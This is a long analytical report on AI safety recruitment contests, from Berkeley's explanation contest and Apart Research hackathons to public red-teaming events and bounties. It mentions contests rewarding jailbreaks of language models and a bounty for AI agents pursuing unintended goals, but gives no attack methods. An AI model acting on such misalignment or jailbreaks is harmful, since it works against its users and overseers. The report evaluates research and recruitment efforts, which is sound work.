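One entrant in the Future Fund's competition, a commenter called porby, had a grant to work on AI safety part of the time. Porby wrote that the entry was "strictly additive" because the hours came out of other business rather than the AI safety work. Without the prize or some other payment, the essay would almost certainly not exist. Porby was an insider by the definition used here, so the competition gained a week of additional work from someone already in the field. In the same discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman questioned whether contests add much good work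 beyond what entrants would otherwise have done, and whether they distribute work or money well.

porby noticed a drawback too. Another prize had created a temptation to keep information back so that the eventual entry would seem more original, though porby published it anyway. Open Philanthropy reduced this temptation by accepting anything first published after 23 September 2022. An author could post a draft that autumn, collect objections and submit a better version by the end of May, which is some of what Oblinger wanted.

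Part-timers still had to work unpaid on the chance of winning. Prizes are cheap for funders because the losers do most of the work for nothing, and 129 of the 135 submissions won nothing. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, tried to spread that risk by letting authors sell a share of whatever they might win. For example, a one in twenty chance of a $25,000 prize is worth $1,250 on average. If an investor pays the author $500 for half of any winnings, the author keeps the $500 whatever the judges decide. But investors must decide that an entry is promising before the judges do, and they are most likely to favor authors they have heard of.

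### Explaining papers at Berkeley

The third contest required much less of its entrants. In spring 2022 Berkeley's effective altruism group ran a Distillation Contest, in which students had to explain an existing piece of AI safety research clearly. They didn't need an original idea, so a student who had only just heard of alignment could finish an entry by reading one paper carefully.

The organiser kept better records than most of how people heard about the contest. An online interest form collected 165 names, and the contest received 48 separate entries from 26 universities. People who filled in the form had most often heard of the contest through a local effective altruism or AI safety group, followed by online advertising. Entrants from outside Berkeley mentioned online advertising and local groups most often, then friends and announcements in class. Many of them had therefore already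 found a group that discussed AI safety, although that contact alone does not mean they were already part of the field.

The organiser paid two students to publicise the contest at Berkeley, and concluded that flyers worked well and that a stall did not, partly because it ran just before exams. There is little evidence for these conclusions. Thirty Berkeley students filled in the form, but only five entered, and about two of those five had seen a flyer.

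The five judges all worked in alignment. Two of them marked each entry for depth, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, and gave it an overall rating. Some judges mark more generously than others, so the organiser divided each score by that judge's average. Nineteen entries were above average for both of their judges, and most of the 17 prizes went to these. The organiser looked separately at entries on which the judges disagreed. One of these received $500, and the organiser found a mistake in the record of its scores.

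| Leading winners | University | Award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Khoja | Berkeley | First place |
| Gabriel Wu | Harvard | Second place |
| Callum McDougall | Cambridge | $500 |
| Jasper Day | Edinburgh | $500 |
| Harrison Gietz | Louisiana State | $500 |
| Sasha Sato | Berkeley | $500 |
| Chinmay Deshpande | Harvard | $500 |
| Yash Dave | Berkeley | $500 |

All eight were students, and most were probably newcomers, but a list of their universities doesn't show who had already received funded training or published. Nine more people won $250. More than a third of the entries won money, so a beginner must have been less likely to be put off by losing than in a contest with six winners.

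Three of Berkeley's five entrants are among the winners in the table. Most of the five had no previous contact with the group, but the organiser mentions only one newcomer as a winner, which suggests that the other two winners already knew the group. With numbers this small, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

The organiser's evidence of recruitment came from the first few weeks. A couple of the new people had joined summer reading groups or come to social events, and one was about to attend an effective altruism conference. An earlier contest with seven entrants had found two able computer science students who had never come across AI safety. The organiser had spent 60 to 80 hours on the work and other people about 70, which the organiser thought worthwhile if a few people went on to careers they would not otherwise have had. That was a reasonable hope in the summer of 2022. Looking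 up people's jobs a few years later would be a fair test of it, especially if the search included the roughly 117 people who had left their names but never entered.

The contest did help other people find promising students. Some asked the organiser for the winners' details so that they could invite them to events. Others wanted names of students to mentor, and the organiser could show them the students' written work. The organiser also consulted Wentworth, whose appeal for clearer explanations of alignment research had inspired the contest, and he judged the first-place winner, Khoja, to be at about the right level for MATS. Khoja had explained one of Wentworth's own papers, so Wentworth was well placed to judge the explanation, but he may also have been generous to a student who had worked hard on his paper.

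## Weekend hackathons as a way into AI safety research, 2022–2026

Berkeley's contest limited the work of entering by asking students to explain someone else's paper, while a hackathon does so by limiting the time. A team forms on Friday and submits a small piece of original research by Sunday night. Apart Research, a mostly remote organisation founded by Esben Kran, has held dozens of AI safety hackathons since autumn 2022. It called the early ones Alignment Jams and now calls them sprints.

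### What a weekend asks of an entrant

In *Join the Interpretability Research Hackathon*, Apart invited teams of one to six people to spend a weekend in November 2022 researching interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside. Teams could take part online or in London, Aarhus or Tallinn. Each had to submit a PDF report, and a panel of judges could award up to $1,000. Apart particularly wanted mid-career people, but it supplied starter code and also welcomed people who could not program.

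If four people work 30 hours each on a hackathon entry and win the whole $1,000, they earn about $8 an hour each, and most teams win nothing. The return in the entry formula therefore has to come from learning and recognition. A newcomer who loses has spent only a weekend, whereas someone who lost in the AI Alignment Prize might have spent a month on their entry. Insiders also have less of an advantage, since they can bring a good idea but are not supposed to bring a finished paper.

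Hackathons also offer support that prizes usually lack. Mentors answer questions while a team is still choosing its method, and Apart invites the best teams to continue after the event.

Hackathons seem to need about two days at minimum. Kran told other organisers that Apart's few one-day events had worked badly except for brainstorming. Teams often had no working code on Sunday morning, and sometimes no settled idea, yet went on to win the top prize. A weekend like that is a fair test of whether someone suits research, because getting stuck and starting again is a large part of the work.

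Apart treated the first Jam as a trial of whether such events produce real research, make participants more confident and could bring many people into the field (*Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*). The event drew 15 participants, who submitted 7 projects (*Results from the language model hackathon*). One team tested how a language model responds to plainly false statements, such as that eggs are vegan. The model was more truthful when asked only to be truthful than when asked to be both truthful and friendly. That is a reasonable result for three people in a weekend, although the organisers thanked one of the three for helping to run the event.

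### Sprint, Studio, fellowship

Apart's main programme has three stages, and people cannot apply directly to the later two. According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, a team's sprint report is its application to the Studio, a stage Apart added in late 2024. Judges usually pick the top 5% to 20% of projects. Studio teams spend two or three weeks polishing the report and about five more developing a proposal for further research. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship, which lasts 12 to 24 weeks and is meant to end in a paper. If teams are of similar size at each stage, between 2% and 8% of those who submit a report become fellows.

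| Stage | Length | What gets a person in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | About 48 hours | A free weekend and enough interest to sign up |
| Studio | Roughly 7 to 8 weeks | The judges' opinion of the team's report |
| Fellowship | 12 to 24 weeks | The research proposal, and at least 10 free hours a week |

Apart Research does not pay its fellows stipends by default, though it provides computing power, travel support and help with grant applications. The fellowship therefore favors people with a secure job and enough free time to work 10 unpaid hours a week for months, and it can exclude someone with two jobs, however good their report was. In an earlier appeal, Apart asked donors for $30,000 to pay 30 fellows $1,000 each.

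The same appeal listed poor selection of fellows among the ways the programme could fail. Teams write the reports together, so judges cannot easily tell who had the idea and who wrote the code. Apart proposed to look at how people collaborated during the sprint and in a trial period afterward.

Apart's current participants have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience. Working professionals make up 74% of them, and the rest are students. Apart looks for people trained in physics, biology, economics or engineering, the kind of outsiders who won on InnoCentive. Many would be new to AI safety even after a decade in another career.

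Research project managers do most of the day-to-day supervision of Apart's own fellows, with only occasional help from experts. This is a sensible response to the shortage of mentors that worried critics of a replacement for the AI Alignment Prize, but it limits how much fellows can learn from experienced alignment researchers. Apart also runs fellowships with expert mentors from partner organisations, and some of these fellowships don't select people through hackathons. For example, candidates applied directly, by the end of May, for a 2026 fellowship with Atlas Computing on checking that software does what its designers meant (*Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*).

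### Counting participants

Apart has published running totals since 2023. Every row of the table except the last comes from a page where Apart was asking for money.

| Date | Events | Participants | Reports | Fellows | Peer-reviewed papers | Job placements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | 13 | over 900 | 168 | not given | not given | not given |
| Around the start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 in 2023 | 3 accepted | 2 expected |
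| Spring 2025 | 42 | over 3,500 | not given | 105 | 22 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 45 | over 5,000 | 485 | 105 | 22 | 30 |
| About January 2026 | 55 | over 6,000 | not given | not given | 22 | not given |

The spring 2025 row is from an appeal in which Apart Research said participants had found work at places including METR, Oxford and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group. The November figures are from JaimeRV (2025), *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, and the last row is from Apart Research's page on Meetup, a website for finding local events. Apart has held large events since then. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams over one weekend in April 2026.

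Some columns seem out of date. The fellow and paper totals did not change between spring and November 2025, although JaimeRV reported a new paper acceptance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in that period. The event total rose by only three over the same months, although JaimeRV counted five hackathons since June. It then rose by ten in about two months, probably because Apart had started to count differently.

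"Participant" is also a loose term. The first Jam had about two participants per report, but the ratio is more than five in the mid-2023 totals and more than ten in the November 2025 totals, even though the 2022 rules limited teams to six people. Part of the rise may be due to a hackathon with over 1,000 participants that was still running on the weekend JaimeRV wrote, so its reports could hardly have been counted. Without 1,000 of those people, the ratio is still about eight. The most likely explanation is that the totals include many people who registered, and perhaps listened to a talk, but never submitted anything. One person who came to five sprints may also count five times.

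Nobody outside Apart seems to have publicly checked these figures. The audit of talent programmes discussed earlier found no outside assessment that Apart had commissioned and published in full.

### Code Red

Code Red, which Apart ran with METR in March 2024, paid entrants by the task instead of giving prizes to the best teams. Entrants had 54 hours to write the difficult, realistic tasks METR needed to test what AI systems can do on their own. METR offered three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, plus bonuses, so a task that takes a software engineer 10 hours could pay $4,500 (*Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*). Entrants could submit several tasks, and could share the money with a tester who checked that each task worked.

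Payments followed a price list, so one person's success did not reduce anyone else's pay, and they were far larger than at an ordinary sprint. The organisers of a local site at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, welcomed all skill levels and promised that people could learn on the spot (*METR x Apart LLM Testing Hackathon Hub @EPFL*). But pay rose with the length of the task, and a beginner is unlikely to design a fair test that takes a professional engineer 10 hours. At the same rate, a one-hour task would earn $450.

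In the appeal, JaimeRV lists "the creation of hundreds of Tasks for METR" among Apart's services to other organisations, and says the work also identified people to hire. JaimeRV does not give the number of entrants, so the appeal is not enough to work out what share METR hired.

One participant did join METR's technical staff. Apart described him as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, and said he joined largely because of the event. He is almost certainly Sami Jawhar, whose hiring JaimeRV credits largely to a hackathon project. Soon after the event, he also contributed to research in Apart's lab that earned an oral presentation at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference.

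Jawhar's is the best-documented case of a hackathon leading to a paid job. Like ARC during the ELK prize, METR was an employer that had set the problem itself and could judge the answers. Jawhar already had the skills, so the weekend seems mainly to have shown him and METR that they suited each other. It may have done more if he had not already been considering AI safety, but whether he had is unclear from Apart's short account.

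### Thirty-three people in Bogotá

In 2026, Apart ran a hackathon weekend at 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, giving teams 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the Bogotá site, where 179 people applied and 33 came on the Friday. On the Sunday, a national election day, 24 were still working. Eleven teams, with 25 people in total, submitted reports.

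The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and Apart paid about $3,030 of that. The total excludes the organiser's six weeks of unpaid evenings and weekends, and the prizes, judging and website that Apart provided for all the sites. The organiser concluded that time was the real limit, and that a part-time volunteer could not keep 33 people working on the subject afterwards.

The Bogotá teams won 4 of the 13 awards and honourable mentions, in a field of 216 submissions. Apart had reserved three of the six main awards for Latin America, so the awards alone overstate how well the teams did, but they also scored well. Three of their 11 projects were in the top 5% of all submissions and six were in the top 20%, where about two would be expected by chance. New Delhi's teams submitted 21 projects, of which two reached the top 20%. Bogotá had expert mentors available all weekend, which the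 organiser believed no other site had, and it may also have had stronger applicants.

According to the organiser, most of the 25 people who submitted had never done AI safety research. The survey evidence for this is thin, because only 13 of the 33 people answered the questionnaire before the event. Two of the 13 had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field, including two with no exposure to it. The other 20 could have had any background, so the makeup of the whole group is very uncertain.

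| Background | Among the 13 who answered | Possible range among all 33 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had published AI safety work | 2 (15%) | 2 to 22 (6% to 67%) |
| Had at most taken a course or read about it | 9 (69%) | 9 to 29 (27% to 88%) |

"Mostly newcomers" is probably right, because the extremes are unlikely and the organiser had met everyone. But the thirteen answers show only that the event attracted at least nine people with little or no background in the field. They are not evidence that newcomers did the winning work, because the questionnaire did not record which teams the two published researchers joined. If those two were on the best teams, the awards are much weaker evidence of unknown talent.

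The 146 people who applied but did not come are more useful than the survey for judging whether the hackathon recruited researchers. Most live in the same country as the people who attended, and they heard about the same event and were interested enough to apply. Looking up both groups in 2028 would take a few days and would come close to the comparison with no-shows in the earlier invented example. It would have the same weakness, which is that people who turn up are keener.

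### A safety track at an ordinary hackathon

People who sign up for an AI safety hackathon have usually heard of AI safety. Georgia Tech's student group tried to reach people who hadn't by adding a safety track to AI ATL, the university's biggest AI hackathon. Yixiong, the group's co-director, reported that about 350 people took part in the event and submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, entered the safety track, which focused on testing models for dangerous or interesting abilities.

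Only six of the 16 projects were solid and relevant. Entrants could submit one project to as many tracks as they liked, and many seem to have added the safety track because doing so had no downside. Most of the six came from people new to AI safety. One team had AI agents play cooperative games such as the prisoner's dilemma and watched what they did. Another tried to compare how well language models and people notice when a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer.

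The group struggled for attention. The main organisers treated the track as a chore, and the other tracks let people use tools they already knew. Participants didn't like reading instructions. Anthropic and Apart lent their names, and METR gave a talk, yet only about 30 people came to each session. Yixiong thought a stall on the first day and in-person speakers could have doubled the number of solid projects.

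Yixiong estimated that about 100 people engaged a little with AI safety and 20 engaged seriously. Those 20 were about 6% of everyone at the hackathon. They are probably a better sign of recruitment than the same share of a crowd that came for AI safety, because most had come for other reasons and the track, rather than an earlier interest, likely introduced them to the problem. The other 300 or so participants would also have made a good comparison group, because they were at the same university hackathon on the same days.

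Yixiong did not report what became of the 20. JaimeRV reported that by November 2025, local organisers at Georgia Tech, in Paris and elsewhere had told Apart about several people who changed careers after its events. JaimeRV gave no number and acknowledged that Apart had kept little data on people at local sites.

### What participants said afterwards

Apart has asked participants about their plans since the first Jam. Esben Kran reported that the 15 people there raised their estimate of the probability that they would work in alignment by 12.5% on average. If the figure means percentage points, a group this small could reach that average with all 15 people moving by 12.5 points, or with two moving by about 94 points and the other 13 not changing.

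In mid-2023, after 13 events, Apart Research reported an average rise of 9.15% in participants' own estimates. In its appeal around the start of 2024, after 19 events, it gave the same figure in percentage points, so it had probably not added the newer answers. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.6 or 8.7 out of 10, and about 80% thought the weekend was at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

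Only the career estimates bear directly on recruitment, and they look much too high. If 3,500 participants each became 9.15 percentage points more likely to work in AI safety, the sprints would have added about 320 people to the field. In spring 2025 Apart knew of 26 placements, including people who would have found such work anyway. Apart surely missed some placements, and other participants will take several years to change jobs, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

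A simpler explanation is that people answer generously on a Sunday night, after two days of hard work with new friends, when the organisers are asking. Those who went home on Saturday probably did not answer at all. Respondents are also predicting their own behaviour, which commits them to nothing. It would be more informative to ask the same people a year later whether they had applied for anything or come to another event.

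### Why some funders paid

Open Philanthropy paid for hackathons from the start. In 2022 it gave Apart $130,050 for four events, about $32,500 each, and filed the grants under risks from advanced AI (Longterm Wiki, *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)*). In January 2025 it gave $161,280 for monthly events and filed the grant under capacity building (Longterm Wiki, *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*), which suggests that it had come to value the events mainly for the people they brought in. Both records come from Longterm Wiki, a site that copies grant databases.

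Smaller donors explained their reasons in the discussion under Apart's 2023 appeal for $50,000 to run five events, including $10,000 for prizes. Renan Araujo gave $5,000 after running an Apart event on AI governance for about 30 people. He worked for Condor Camp, which looks for talented Brazilian students, and Apart had saved him from having to write questions and find speakers and judges. He was unsure of the projects' quality but thought it mattered less than finding people. His best example was a former camp member who had stopped working on AI governance, then led a team at the hackathon, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship. The hackathon was useful in bringing this person back, but the camp had already found them.

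Another donor, Yashvardhan Sharma, mostly deferred to Araujo's judgement, and a third had heard great things about Kran. This is normal for small grants, but it means several endorsements depended on one person's experience of one weekend. Erin Robertson, who had hosted three of the events in London, liked that she could offer technical content without mentoring people herself, and said that OpenAI's blog had cited one team's work.

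By spring 2025 Apart was nearly out of money and asked for $954,800 to keep eight full-time staff for a year. A past participant who had donated about $300 asked publicly why the large funders had stepped back (*Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*). Apart replied that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for work on catastrophic risks, had ranked Apart's application second among those handled by the same grant officer, but had turned it down because the fund was short of money. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped and had engaged little with its applications.

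This is only Apart's account, since the discussion does not include either funder's reasons. Apart also wrote that it had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered to funders and had used too few of them. If that is true, it is a poor incentive, because organisers short of money will collect anecdotes rather than follow up with everyone who attended, which costs more. By November 2025 Apart had about four full-time staff.

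Apart's own prices give a rough estimate of what its route costs. JaimeRV put the cost of a 300-person hackathon at about $12,500, a Studio place at $1,000 and a fellowship at $5,000. At the rates of spring 2025, about 9 of the 300 participants would become fellows, which would require about 22 Studio places. The total is roughly $80,000, and the weekend itself makes up less than a sixth of it. About two of the 300 would go on to placements, at some $36,000 each. The estimate excludes the value of participants' unpaid time and assumes that every placement is due to Apart.

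### Do hackathons find unknown talent?

JaimeRV's appeal names six people whose careers Apart helped.

| Person | Before | What Apart provided | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sami Jawhar | Entrepreneur, trained in physics and robotics | Hackathon | Technical staff, METR |
| Cameron Tice | Not given | Hackathon | Founder, Geodesic Research |
| Zainab Ali Majid | Digital forensics | Fellowship | Founder, Asymmetric Security |
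| Philip Quirke | IT, no experience of AI | Not specified | Research lead at Martian, then a role at FAR.AI |
| Luke Marks | Not given | Fellowship | Research fellow, Anthropic |
| Prithvi Shahani | Not given | Portfolio of work | Anthropic |

Quirke is the strongest case for the claim. He came from IT with no background in AI, calls the experience a transformation, and has since produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants. Majid traces all her work in AI security to Apart. Luke Marks (not the Sam Marks who won the ELK prize) estimates that the fellowship saved him 1.5 to 2 years, which implies that he expected to reach the same point without it. JaimeRV does not say what four of the six did before. Apart's spring 2025 appeal gives Jawhar's background, but it is unclear whether Tice, Marks and Shahani were newcomers.

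Several of the employers had worked with Apart beforehand. METR ran Code Red with it. Martian, an AI company that hired four people for a new interpretability team and other posts, ran a hackathon with Apart that led into a fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on how AI systems interact and is also on Apart's list of placements, held a weekend hackathon with Apart that drew over 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions. It used the results in a report on the risks of having many AI agents. The World Bank's hire of Solatorio fits this pattern, since the bank saw Solatorio's work in a contest it had set itself. An organiser who wants hackathons to lead to jobs would do well to let an employer choose the problem and read the entries.

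Some entrants already had relevant training or experience. Apart published a testimonial from a MATS scholar about its first interpretability weekend. Alex Foote, whose project from that weekend became a paper with him as lead author, was a data scientist with a master's degree. Hackathons can still help such people by giving them a deadline and teammates, much as the AI Alignment Prize got Garrabrant to finish an old draft.

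Apart knew of placements for about 0.7% of its participants up to spring 2025. The share of individuals placed is higher if many took part more than once, or if the total includes people who only registered. Apart's totals do not separate first-time from returning participants, so the number of newcomers who come back is unknown. Apart also has not published a comparison with people who signed up but did not take part. The early signs from individual careers are good enough to justify investigating further.

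Sharma suggested in 2023 that Apart track participants' careers. Kran replied that people had gone on to jobs at Apart, Oxford and ARC's evaluations team, but that Apart had lacked the capacity to follow everyone. More than two years and 4,000 participants later, JaimeRV wrote that Apart was working to improve its tracking.

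## Red-teaming and machine learning contests, 2023–2026

Red-teaming a model means testing it by trying to make it misbehave. AI companies pay specialists to do this before releasing a model, and since 2023 several organisers have opened the work to the public through contests. An entrant types messages to a model, and software or a judge soon reports whether the attempt succeeded. A first attempt takes a few minutes, compared with a weekend for a hackathon.

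Quick scoring changes two terms in the entry formula. Starting takes almost no effort, and entrants learn early how good their chances are, so someone with no talent for the task can stop after an hour, whereas an essay writer may spend a month on an entry and then wait weeks for a verdict. Scores also don't depend on credentials, so insiders lose the advantage they have when judges know their names. Contests with quick scoring attract hundreds or thousands of people, some from well outside research. Other machine learning contests of the same period asked for a written report or a complete benchmark, and their known winners are more like those of a research prize.

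### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In August 2023 three groups, including the non-profit SeedAI, ran a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies over two and a half days. Each participant had a 50-minute session to try as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake. Participants held about eight conversations each on average.

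The organisers tried to attract people who would probably not have come otherwise. SeedAI and a network of community colleges looked for students to sponsor, and 220 students and others from under-represented organisations came from 18 states, making up about 10% of participants. Black Tech Street, a community group, brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. Berkeley's Distillation Contest had mostly reached students through groups they already knew, whereas many of these visitors encountered the subject because someone sponsored them. If several of them later worked in AI safety, that would be decent evidence of recruitment, but the organisers' findings, summarised by OODA Loop (2024), cover the models' behaviour and don't show whether any did.

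The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. Cody Ho, a Stanford computer science student specialising in AI, came first with 510 points. Alex Gray of Berkeley came second with 440 and enjoyed applying existing knowledge of generative AI. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, which draws on a New York Times report, Ho entered five times and achieved two of the four winning scores. The five sessions totalled just over four hours, so Ho had five times as long as a visitor who played once, as well as relevant training.

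At the 2024 convention, the organisers asked for written reports of flaws in a model and offered $10,000 in bounties. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports and received $7,400. Turnout was less than a quarter of the previous year's. The first event had novelty, sponsored visitors and White House support, and writing a report is more work than typing at a model for 50 minutes. The winner of the grand prize for the best single report wrote about the experience on the website of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and so probably already knew the field.

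### Who takes part in Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan ran its first contest in September and October 2024, with $40,000 in prizes and 631 participants. It then opened the Arena, a website where people can compete all year. In October 2025 Gray Swan put the Arena's membership at more than 6,600 and the rewards paid at more than $350,000. These figures are imprecise, since Gray Swan (2025) had claimed over $370,000 in rewards in June.

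Kahn put the community at about 15,000 people by October 2026, based on participation in the Arena's chat server. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims more than 23,000 but doesn't explain what it counts. Far fewer people compete at any one time. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports 464 participants in a contest whose results appeared in March 2026, about 3% of Kahn's figure. The $300,000 contest that opened in October 2026 will bring total prizes to at least $650,000 if Gray Swan pays the full amount.

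The members' backgrounds are harder to establish. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that a Melbourne lawyer had outperformed everyone else on the first version of the Arena. In an announcement, the company also lists writers and students among its best testers and says that some began with "zero formal background". But Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes the whole community as security professionals. Both descriptions may be partly true, but Gray Swan benefits from telling potential members about the lawyer, and one example doesn't show how many lawyers tried and failed.

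Some entrants have no experience. *My First AI Red Team* (2026) describes signing up for a Gray Swan event immediately after hearing of it, having only read about red-teaming online. The barrier to entry has risen since 2024, though. Fredrikson says that testing AI agents, which browse the web and take actions for their users, requires much more technical skill than testing a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Membership hasn't fallen, but he thinks it would have without a lot of work by the company. He still expects an undergraduate from a non-technical subject to become fairly competent without years of experience. The redesigned Arena offers training certificates and, between the main contests, easier challenges for beginners.

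### How the Arena's prize money spread

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan and UK AISI held a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes, about half of all the money the Arena had paid by that October. Gray Swan (2025) reports that thousands of people made 1.8 million attempts and that 161 people won money. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 8% won. The top ten took about $53,700, or 31%, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780. The prizes came to less than ten cents per attempt.

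The five leaders all finished with 924 successes, probably the maximum possible, and were ranked by speed, which may depend on who had the most free time that month. Gray Swan also set aside some prizes for people who succeeded for the first time. Like the World Bank's bonus award, these prizes let newcomers win something without having to beat the regulars.

Eight of the top ten were also among the Arena's 15 highest earners by October 2025.

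| Competitor | Won in the 2025 contest | Won on the Arena by October 2025 | Share from the one contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyatt Walls | $5,914 | $10,870 | 54% |
| Bob1 | $6,740 | $9,516 | 71% |
| Clovis Mint | $9,262 | $9,483 | 98% |
| zardav | $7,332 | $7,997 | 92% |
| Scrattlebeard | $5,205 | $7,253 | 72% |
| diogenesofsinope | $2,932 | $7,112 | 41% |
| P1njec70r | $6,436 | $6,448 | almost 100% |
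| Strigiformes | $3,659 | $4,667 | 78% |

All eight are repeat winners, but most earned the bulk of their money in one month. The 15 highest earners, 0.2% of the members, had won about $108,700 between them, or 31% of $350,000. Three repeat winners took a larger share of the AI Alignment Prize. Even the highest earner won less than $11,000 in about a year, too little to live on.

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, told Forbes that he had entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. That is less than $10 a challenge, so he would have had to finish each in under 20 minutes to earn $30 an hour. He started for fun, partly because he enjoyed seeing AI fail, and came to think the testing was important. Money seems a minor motive for someone with his job, which he had not left.

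Gray Swan's rules for one contest set a minimum payment of $100 and carry smaller winnings over to later contests. This gives someone who wins $60 a reason to return, but a student who badly needs the money has to keep competing to get it.

### Contests that ask for written work

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download, and offered $500,000 on Kaggle to people who found new flaws in the smaller one. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI wanted researchers, developers and hobbyists to take part, and that the smaller model would run on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Turkmenportal, teams of up to five had 21 days to make a single submission, and a panel of experts would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each.

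MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a machine learning centre in Munich, reports more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Even if there were 700 entries, all from full teams of five, at most 3,500 people submitted anything, so at least 2,400 participants submitted nothing. Fewer than 2% of the entries won. One winner was Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. Shuo Chen, who led a top-20 team, was already doing research in a university group. Institutions announce their members' successes, so a hobbyist who won would be easy to miss.

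The contest at least introduced some entrants to working researchers. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a closing workshop at which 15 teams presented their work after talks by an OpenAI researcher and by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who had won $20,000 in the ELK contest three years earlier. Entrants who want to do research probably gain more from presenting to people like Marks than from a place on a leaderboard, but only about one entry in 40 was presented.

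Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates risks from AI, paid for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that the contest received 295 submissions between 5 August and 9 September 2025. The nine winners received a total of $3,750, with one award of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. An agent ran each example so that the organisers could see whether the behaviour occurred, a language model screened the records, and people made the final choice.

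Anyone who could program a little could enter Palisade's bounty, and Palisade supplied a template. The first criterion was an example's potential to go viral, and another was how easily non-experts could grasp the threat, so the bounty rewarded skill at demonstration as much as research skill. The list of awards gives the titles of the winning entries but not the names of the people who submitted them. Two titles differ only in the AI model named, so one person may have won twice. Palisade also published the submissions, including the losing ones, so an employer can look for promising people among the 286 who won nothing. The forum discussions of most essay prizes also make this possible, but red-teaming leaderboards do not.

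SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, was much closer to a research prize. Entrants had from March 2024 to February 2025 to submit a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, on some aspect of safety. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports almost 100 submissions and $250,000 in prizes, with three winners receiving $50,000 each and five receiving $20,000 each.

The Center for AI Safety lists 72 authors for the eight winning benchmarks, and none of them appears on two. The first-prize entry Cybench has 27 authors, who would get about $1,850 each from an equal split. Igor Ivanov was the only person to win alone. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, Andy Zhang made Cybench with a team of computer science students, under three Stanford professors. Some of the students may have been new to AI safety, but a university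 laboratory got them working on it, and government institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench before it won the prize.

AgentDojo, which also won a first prize, came from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It had appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, before the deadline, so its team were already insiders when the judging began. Jan had warned that the panel for AI Alignment Awards would put off established machine learning researchers. Such researchers did enter SafeBench, whose four judges included Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded Gray Swan. The larger prizes and a subject close to ordinary machine learning could explain this as well as the choice of judges could.

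| Contest | What an entrant produced | Entries | Average prize money per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON 2023 | Attempts during 50 minutes | 2,244 people | $6 |
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | Attempts on 25 models | 631 people | $63 |
| Misalignment bounty, 2025 | An example that others could reproduce | 295 | $13 |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | A written report | over 600 | about $830 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | A benchmark | nearly 100 | about $2,500 |

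The quick contests pay badly on average, and they draw many entrants because entrants risk little. SafeBench paid far more, but an outsider who spent several months on a benchmark had about a one in twelve chance of winning, and was competing with teams already funded by their employers or universities.

### Amazon pays students in advance

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge avoids that problem by paying its teams before they start. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Amazon Artificial General Intelligence, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which five university teams built automated testers and five built AI coding assistants meant to resist them. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names teams from Purdue University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the winners for attack and defence, respectively.

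For the 2026 contest, Amazon invited proposals and planned to choose up to ten teams. It promised each team $250,000 in sponsorship, and the winners up to $700,000 in total prizes. Ten teams would receive $2.5 million in advance, 78% of the maximum combined sponsorship and prizes. This makes the challenge more like a fellowship than an open contest, because Amazon selects people first and most of the money does not depend on winning. A student without savings can afford to take part, but only if professors at their university write a successful proposal. The misalignment bounty, by contrast, was open to submissions from anyone.

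Ten teams from five countries, some of them returning champions, joined the 2026 contest, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Engaging the AI community through building, research, and shared learning*. The Czech team, a runner-up in 2025, returned. The teams attended a training camp in Seattle in February and began competing in March, and Amazon planned to announce the winners in October. Every team must publish a paper, so each student author counts as an insider by the definition used here, whatever the team's final ranking.

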